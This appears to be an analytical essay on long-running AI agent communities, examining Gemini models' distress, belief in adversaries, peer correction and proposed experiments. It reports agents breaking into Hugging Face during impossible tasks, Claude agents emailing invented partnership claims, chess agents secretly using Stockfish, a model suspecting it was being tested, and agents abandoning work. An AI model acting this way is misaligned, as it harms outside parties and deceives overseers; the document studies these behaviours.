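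A little evidence suggests that accumulated memory changes agents' behavior in other ways. In Thing of Things, Tekofsky describes asking agents with blank memories in a separate test village to open a Twitter account. The Claude models all declined or gave up, some on ethical grounds and some because a CAPTCHA stopped them. Tekofsky adds that long-running agents sometimes don't object to things that fresh ones refuse. However, staff had helped the main Village's agents set up their Twitter accounts, so the two groups did not face quite the same request.

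Long-lasting beliefs are therefore an addition to tests of a single agent, but they come from running for months with a memory file. One agent running alone with the same scaffold could also have them.

The vending runs suggest that an agent can write a plea like the one of July 2025 without a real audience, since Sonnet appealed to executives and the FBI in a simulation where neither existed. The Village had readers who could act, and staff did so the day after the plea. An audience seems to affect what happens after an agent asks for help more than whether it asks. Organisers could check this by giving a helpdesk address to only half of a set of agents, then comparing how often each half describes itself as trapped.

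### Peers who confirm an error and peers who correct it

An agent alone can keep a mistake going for hundreds of messages without anyone agreeing with it, as Sonnet did. In a group, another agent can also report the mistake back to it. The list of 93 contacts became more convincing when three other agents began to look for it. In the dispute over the loan in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly concluded that it had been hacked, and floomf2653 faults GLM-5.2 for never considering that Opus 4.5 might be mistaken. A test of one agent can't produce this effect unless the tester scripts the other agents, as in the quiz on false memories.

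For beliefs, this is the clearest thing a group adds. There is no equally good case in which one agent's despair confirmed another's.

Correction by peers may be just as important, because lone agents rarely recover. Backlund and Petersson describe one recovery in detail, that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It had declared its business a failure by message 245, and it begged for relief around message 970. It then began writing about itself as a character in a story, and around message 1,081 the character noticed the date on a delivery email. Gemini restocked the machine and made some sales. In June 2026, other agents in the Village got Gemini 2.5 Pro to retract its belief in nine minutes.

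A single-agent test can measure part of the effect of helpful colleagues. When Soligo et al. added reassuring lines to the prompts, such as telling Gemma that proving a puzzle impossible was also a win, its average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of its replies still scored high. In June 2026, Gemini's colleagues could offer it tests as well as reassurance.

However, the other agents corrected Gemini only after staff told them to help, though they had been reading about its unbroken watch for weeks. The episode also doesn't show that a group is necessary, since one patient colleague with access to the screen might have done the same.

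### Gemini 3 Pro and its successors

Researchers can compare models more fairly in a laboratory, where every model gets the same prompts, than in the Village. The Village's advantage is that its conditions are realistic and last for months. In 2025, when the agents' goal was to play as many games as possible, most played between one and five. In Thing of Things, Tekofsky recalls that Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about twenty and declared them all broken in some way. The agents had the same week, goal and web, so the difference must lie in the agents themselves, including their memories and how accurately they click.

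Gemini 3 Pro is a closer comparison because it came from the same company. It worked in the Village from 19 November 2025 to 9 March 2026, for 316 active hours. Tekofsky wrote that it persisted through setbacks without expressing distress, whereas the older model had despaired and given up. Writing in the same month, Kozobarich and Horwitz said it treated the Village as a battlefield. It called its tasks "Operations" and its inbox a "war of attrition". When Binksmith politely asked the agents to stop posting large blocks of data in the chat, the model recorded an "ADMINISTRATIVE ALERT".

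It also suspected it was being tested. Kozobarich and Horwitz quote it wanting to make sure it was a "good agent" and comparing its situation to a security investigation. In its reasoning, it gave the date as the last day of 2025 "in this simulation". The two observers attribute some of this to the model's reluctance to believe that time had passed since its training data ended. Tekofsky noticed the same suspicion but saw less of it in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

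These accounts are compatible if "distress" means despairing and giving up. Someone under siege can work hard without despairing, and Gemini 3 Pro did work hard. AI Digest records that the agent solved all 110 challenges in a security exercise by sending commands directly instead of using the web page. When it lost a competition, it wrote, "I accept the lower ranking". But if "distress" also includes calling oneself persecuted, then its claim that the Village "evolves specific resistances" is distress language, and the organisers' statement is wrong.

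Some of the agent's suspicion was reasonable. The Village is an experiment in which strangers watch how agents behave, so an agent that thinks it is being tested is partly right. The belief might protect it, since a setback matters less in a simulation. It could equally make the agent feel persecuted, because in a test someone must have designed the obstacles.

The comparison also favours the newer model because it spent less time in the Village. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been there for over nine months before anyone recorded its belief in an adversary, and Gemini 3 Pro left after less than four. Nobody knows whether Gemini 3 Pro would have formed a similar belief if it had stayed until the following autumn.

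Its successors have stayed longer. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that model had run for 1,166 hours by November 2026. It repeated itself and tended to announce successes too early. During a game with secret saboteurs, where suspicion was reasonable, it declared "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" over a proposed code change, then took the blame the next morning. Twitter suspended its account in the autumn, and staff later told it to stop contacting people. It responded by writing a 239-chapter thesis called "The Architecture of Friction" in one morning.

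That title recalls the older Geminis' Atlas of Friction, but the thesis was about the physics of hardware. The model may have picked up the word from the Village's shared history or from training all three share. The summary mentions no plea or enemy. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes that model, which joined in May 2026, as relentlessly productive and grateful. Models wrote both summaries and could easily have left out a mood, but an enemy as prominent as Gemini 2.5 Pro's would have been hard to miss.

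These models also had different work. Each agent had pursued its own goal since July 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much of its work by writing scripts, which may have left it with fewer misclicks to explain. The later Geminis' steadiness may therefore come from better training, more accurate clicking or less use of the mouse.

### Runs without the group

The organisers have twice removed the group or its chat to see what changed. In the solo runs, which removed the group altogether, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village, according to Tekofsky. This suggests that agents don't need company to get things done. It does not show whether a lone agent gets discouraged sooner, since two agents can reach the same result with very different amounts of complaint.

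The organisers also repeated the gaming goal without letting agents share information in the chat. In the original, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored higher than they would have alone. Without the chat, agents kept playing the first game they chose. This is some of the best evidence from the Village that the chat changes what agents do, because the organisers changed one condition and kept the goal the same.

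Neither experiment measured distress, at least in Tekofsky's account, but the logs of the gaming runs, which the organisers presumably kept, might still help with that. Tekofsky doesn't say which models took part in the repeat. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the logs would show whether it again declared one game after another broken. Its habit of doing so depended partly on the chat if it stuck with its first game this time, and had little to do with the chat if it declared twenty games broken again.

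### Despair, reward and misconduct

In August 2026 the organisers proposed a more general reason why their agents rarely despair. They were responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents, most of them working on impossible tasks, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The organisers hypothesise that an agent rewarded for success enters a despair state when its task is impossible, and that this state pushes it into misconduct. Village agents have also had hopeless goals, such as reducing global poverty, but nobody rewards or selects them for succeeding, and the organisers think the agents probably know this.

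They offer Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence. It has trouble with almost any task, so they think that simply being a long-running agent is an "impossible task" for it, and that its despair pushed it into misalignment.

Gemini's behaviour fits only half of the hypothesis. If the organisers are right about the order of events, it supports the link from despair to misconduct. But Gemini also received no reward in the Village, and it still despaired. The organisers could reply that the relevant reward came earlier, when Google trained the model. The comparison of models before and after training partly supports this, since training made Gemma more prone to distress. But the same kind of training made Qwen and OLMo less prone to it, and Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details that might explain the difference.

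Their tests suggest another reason for the Village's calm. Gemma, which was offered no reward, became distressed over impossible puzzles only when someone kept telling it that it was wrong. Nobody tells a Village agent that it has failed to reduce global poverty, and it can always build another web page and report progress. A "Publish" button that doesn't work is much more like a rejection, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints were about buttons that didn't work.

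Misconduct doesn't require despair, either. Tekofsky reported in February that during the poverty and game-building goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims about partnerships with charities or about who was using their game. In the chess tournament, the only agents to win by checkmate were using Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. Neither account describes these agents as desperate. The organisers later wrote that none of their agents stepped out of bounds over the poverty goal, but they may have meant something more serious, such as breaking into other systems.

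In these sources, a model that becomes distressed usually stops working on its task. Sonnet closed its vending business, Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew from the chess tournament, and Gemini 2.5 Flash told the testers that it would no longer respond to messages calling it wrong. Haiku's threats are the main exception. Stopping can do harm if someone depends on the work, but it is much less serious than a break-in.

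An experiment could separate the effects of reward and rejection. Researchers would give every agent the same impossible task and tell half of them that their score decides whether their model stays in use. Within each half, they would tell half the agents after every attempt that they had failed. If the hypothesis is right, agents that believe their score matters should show the most despair and the most rule-breaking, and the despair should come before the rule-breaking. If rejection is the cause, despair should follow the failure messages whatever the agents believe about their scores. Telling an agent about a reward is a weaker intervention than training it under one, so a negative result would not rule the hypothesis out.

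### Why one copy of each model is not enough

Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from every other agent in the Village in its model, its memory, its interactions with the others and its trouble with its tools. Binksmith and the other organisers also gave the Gemini agents extra rules about clicking, and the agents spent long periods in separate chat rooms. If Gemini 2.5 Pro believes something that no other agent believes, any of these differences could be the reason.

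DeepSeek-V3.2 is also an imperfect comparison. It can't process images, so the organisers gave it a command line and no mouse, which means it can't misclick. But it is also a different model from a different company, and it joined months later. Any of these differences could explain an absence of complaints about dead buttons.

The Village has come closest to repeating a run with its second copy of Claude Opus 4.5. But that copy ran in a different scaffold, and the organisers compared only how competent the two copies were.

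A single copy also provides very little evidence about how often something happens. Suppose a fraction *p* of all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would publish a plea if they lived through the same months. The chance that a single copy publishes one is then *p*, and the one copy observed did. The exact 95% confidence interval excludes only values of *p* that would have made this result less than 2.5% likely, so it runs from 2.5% (one copy in forty) to 100%.

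For Gemini 3 Pro, which published no plea, the same calculation gives 0% to 97.5%. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so these two histories alone can't show that the newer model is less likely to plead for help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in an adversary doesn't count as a second trial, because the same copy carried its memory from one episode to the other. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's wide interval overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes that somebody chose the agent and the behaviour before looking, but people noticed this agent because it did something strange.

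One case is enough to show that something can happen, and Tekofsky claims no more than that, calling the Village's events "existence proofs".

### Runs that would separate the causes

To find the cause of the July 2025 plea, researchers could rerun the merchandise competition repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Each run would start from Gemini's memory file as it stood on 26 June, the first day of the competition.

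| Agent | Memory at the start | Setting | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | Same group | How often the plea recurs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blank | Same group | Its memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | Alone | Its peers |
| Claude Opus 4 | Gemini's | Same group | The model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude's | Same group | The content of the memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | Same group, with commands in place of clicks | Its tools |

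The swaps between Gemini and Claude matter because a cause may work only in combination with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of Gemini copies publish a plea when started with Gemini's memory and 30% when started with Claude's. If 10% of Claude copies do so with Gemini's memory and none with Claude's, then Gemini's memory adds 50 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude. Neither the model nor the memory could then be called the cause on its own.

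Before swapping memories between models, researchers would have to change the names in them. In November 2026 Gemini's file began "My name is Gemini 2.5 Pro". Even with the names changed, Claude might notice that the style of such a file was not its own. A calm model might also continue a distressed text simply because the text is there. When Soligo and colleagues had models continue replies that were already extremely distressed, no model consistently recovered, and even the version of Gemma they had trained to stay calm scored high 38% of the time. Gemma 4 did better in a similar test by Dhoot and Shah, where its frustration dropped sharply in the replies after the inserted ones. It would be best to try several receiving models.

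Each condition needs to be repeated with several separate groups. Ten copies of Gemini in one chat would influence each other, so they would amount to much less than ten independent trials. If every group with the old memory produced a plea and no group with a blank memory did, four groups of each would be enough, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. If the true rates were 70% and 20%, showing a difference would take about 15 to 20 groups of each.

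The cost of running a group long enough to test for the plea is manageable. Binksmith put the Village's computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month when over 15 agents were running 20 hours a week, or roughly $8 per agent-hour. Gemini published its plea after ten working days of two hours each, so running a group of four for that long would cost about $640. Running each row in the table twenty times would cost about $70,000.

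The belief in an adversary would be far more expensive to reproduce. It formed sometime between February and June 2026, a period of about 350 running hours. At the same rate, running one agent alone for that long would cost about $2,800, and running a group of 15 would cost about $42,000. Researchers could afford to run Gemini alone many times but the full group only once or twice. Replaying the other agents' messages from the Village's logs to a new copy of Gemini would be cheaper. The copy would see the same chat messages as the original, but the other agents could not reply to it.
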